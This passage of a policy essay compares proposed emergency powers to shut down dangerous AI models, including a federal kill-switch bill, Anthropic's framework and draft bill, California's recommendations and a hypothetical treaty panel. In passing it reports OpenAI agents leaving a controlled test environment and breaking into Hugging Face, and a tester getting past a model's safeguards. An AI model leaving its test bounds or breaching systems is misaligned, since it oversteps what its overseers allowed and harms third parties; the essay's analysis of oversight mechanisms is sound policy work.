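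The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, a step Democrats have resisted in other bills. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should take that step only if the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework.

#### California's recommendations

California's proposed shutdown power would apply only if a company refused to contain a system, so officials would have to ask first. That should keep wrongful orders few, because most companies would probably deal with an obvious danger themselves. But asking would also use up some of the available time. Johnson reports that the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

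State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

#### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Immediate order, but 15 days to report | Secretary within 7 days, then a court | In committee in late August |
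| Anthropic's framework | One of four failings | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Provisional orders for imminent catastrophes | Fast court review | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent threat above the stated damage or casualties | A federal judge | 72 hours for an evaluator to report | The judge rules before any suspension | Circulating in October |
| California's recommendations | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Immediate order, 48 hours to report | For the legislature to settle | Not yet a bill |

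The status of the Kill Switch Act comes from PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year. Two other efforts in Congress overlap with these proposals. The House's FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

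The June dispute, the one event of 2026 that may have needed an emergency order, shows how differently the proposals would work. A tester had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but no covered incident was known, so the Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed an order. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the Commerce Department to convince a judge, perhaps with better evidence than the verbal account Anthropic says it received. California's version comes closest to allowing the order, since the government says Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

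### Unclear triggers

Klaassen and Frazier object that shutdown proposals don't specify who would act, on what and when. They also describe the pressure on lawmakers. After the summer's incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Under that pressure, legislators may pass an emergency power first and leave the details for later.

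The Kill Switch Act would have a cabinet secretary act, and Anthropic's draft would have a court do so, but what an order would switch off is less settled. Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever issues an order has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would cause the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. An official who does not know this is likely to order the broadest shutdown available. Regular drills with developers would help, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure.

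The timing question is the hardest, because lawmakers who could write a perfectly clear trigger could adopt an if-then rule instead of an emergency power. An emergency power is most useful for dangers that nobody described in advance, so its trigger has to be somewhat vague. Lawmakers can still specify how much harm must be at stake and how strong the evidence must be, while leaving open how the harm might come about. Anthropic's draft sets figures for damage and casualties, but it limits the power to three causes, which could exclude a danger nobody has thought of.

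### Unchecked government power

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. On this view, the government needs restraining rules as urgently as the companies do. A model's answers include a great deal of political and scientific speech, all of which would stop if an official switched off the model.

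This objection is strong against a vague statute, but it also applies to having no statute. In June, the US government stopped two models under export rules that Congress had not written for this purpose. So the choice for the United States may be between a power with standards and one without them. Rep. Ted Lieu made a similar point when he said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

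However, a new power restrains the government only if the law also stops it from using existing powers to do the same thing. Anthropic's draft appears to do this by barring everyone except the court from suspending a model. The Kill Switch Act does not, so an administration that disliked the Act's conditions could keep using export controls. A rule from Anthropic's framework would also help by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and forbidding it to favour or penalise a developer for unrelated reasons. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to restrict its rivals' equally capable models too.

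Critics can fairly question Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the framework would not burden small competitors, because it would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The high trigger in the October draft is a better reason for suspicion, since it would protect Anthropic from most orders.

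### Shutdown controls as a security weakness

CyberScoop's commentary compares mandatory kill switches with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit this access. The commentary argues that a shutdown control is a similar deliberate weakness. Attackers will look for it, and any who find it could take down every service that depends on the model.

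The commentary concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip exposed private messages while a kill switch threatens only a system's availability. A more important difference seems to be that the Kill Switch Act would not give officials a control of their own. The company would have to keep the means of shutting down its own model, and the government could order it to do so. Developers can already turn off the models they host, so the bill would add little for an attacker to exploit. Emergency shutdown systems are also standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they improve safety.

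The security objection is stronger against controls that work outside the developer's own servers. CyberScoop's commentary also criticises a separate bill that it says would put kill switches in AI chips. A flaw in those switches could affect many companies at once. Forged or mistaken orders are a danger even with a simple switch, so a company should have to confirm an order through a second channel before acting on it.

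The commentary also makes two complaints about how the bill is drafted. It is right that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, since a company that earned less than $500 million a year from its model could build something dangerous and remain outside the bill. Its claim that the exemption for structured testing would exclude the incidents that prompted the bill is less certain. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they broke into Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the exemption ends when a model affects anything outside the test.

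The commentary argues that mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability would reduce risk more than kill switches. Those measures would probably prevent more incidents, and they would lower p by leaving fewer cases for an emergency power to catch. But they would not help officials if a model already in use turned out to be dangerous.

### Acting for other states or over them

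A state without a frontier developer could benefit more than most from a fast order under another country's emergency power, because its hospitals and power companies may be less able to withstand an AI-assisted attack than those of a richer country. But its citizens have no vote in choosing the government that issues the order.

Their incentives can lead them to do too little. In the invented example, if the developer's home state received 20% of the benefit and bore 60% of the cost of wrongful orders, its government would weigh a benefit of $120 million a year against a cost of $216 million and reject the power. The other states together would have gained $480 million at a cost of $144 million.

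Officials can also go too far when they aim an order only at foreigners, as in June. Such an order causes less disruption at home, so the government has less reason to check the evidence carefully. If orders had to apply equally at home and abroad, officials would have to answer to their own citizens for each mistake, and a government could not use safety as an excuse to keep an advantage for its own companies.

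A state could try to protect itself with its own switch, but the switch would control little. In September, the British government rejected calls for one, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A country could stop some local misuse by blocking a foreign service within its borders, but attackers elsewhere could still use the model against it, and its own businesses would lose access.

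Under the Kill Switch Act, a foreign government would have no right to ask for an order or to see the evidence. The company would have to notify the model's operators and users as far as practicable, so a foreign government that used the model should hear about a shutdown, but one that didn't use it and feared an attack with it might not.

A treaty panel could do better, depending on who sits on it. If states without a frontier developer chose one of the hypothetical panel's three members, and any two members could issue an order, those states would have real influence but no veto. The panel would still take eight days. If the developers' home states chose all three members, the panel would be imposing its decisions on everyone else, even when those decisions helped them.

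### Rights that cost little time

An emergency procedure could give other states several rights without becoming much slower. The estimates below use the panel of three, which takes 8 days to put an order into effect, and the remote conference, which takes 25.

| Right | Effect on an order |
|---|---|
| Request a determination | No delay, and perhaps an earlier start |
| Receive the evidence with the order | No delay |
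| Comment before the order | 1 to 2 days |
| Force a review while the order stays in force | No delay |
| Suspend the order until the review ends | Up to 25 days |

Any state could request a determination by sending the panel evidence, and would receive a reasoned answer within, say, two days. This might reveal a danger sooner, because misuse may appear first in a country far from the developer. However, staff would have to spend time on weak or politically motivated requests. The panel could require a minimum of evidence, but a state with no testing laboratory would need help to meet that requirement.

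The panel could send every government a short account of the danger and recommended precautions with the order. Sending full technical details would be riskier, since a leaked method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Testers nominated by the other states could examine those details at a secure laboratory, but the order would have to exempt them from its restrictions.

A two-day comment period before the decision would raise the panel's total from 8 days to 10. The panel would still finish in time if attackers need a month, but not if they need nine days. When time is short, the panel could skip this period and invite comments immediately after the decision.

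A small group of states, perhaps five, could force a review by calling the remote conference to confirm, change or lift an order. The order should stay in force until the conference decides, as it would under the Kill Switch Act. If the order lapsed after 30 days unless the conference approved it, states would not need to organise a challenge. In the original cost example, 30 days is the longest a wrongful order can last before the power costs more than it is worth, so a confirmation vote on day 25 would leave only five days for any delay.

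The right to a review should also cover the panel's refusals to act. If only orders can be reviewed, a state that fears an attack cannot appeal when the panel refuses to act. Reviews would then correct false alarms but not missed threats, which may be the worse error for that state. A conference that needs 25 days would often be too late to reverse a refusal, so a second panel with different members should reconsider it within a few days.

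A government with power over developers could give other states the right to make requests and see its evidence while keeping control of the final decision. These rights could begin with agreements between individual governments, before any treaty creates a panel.
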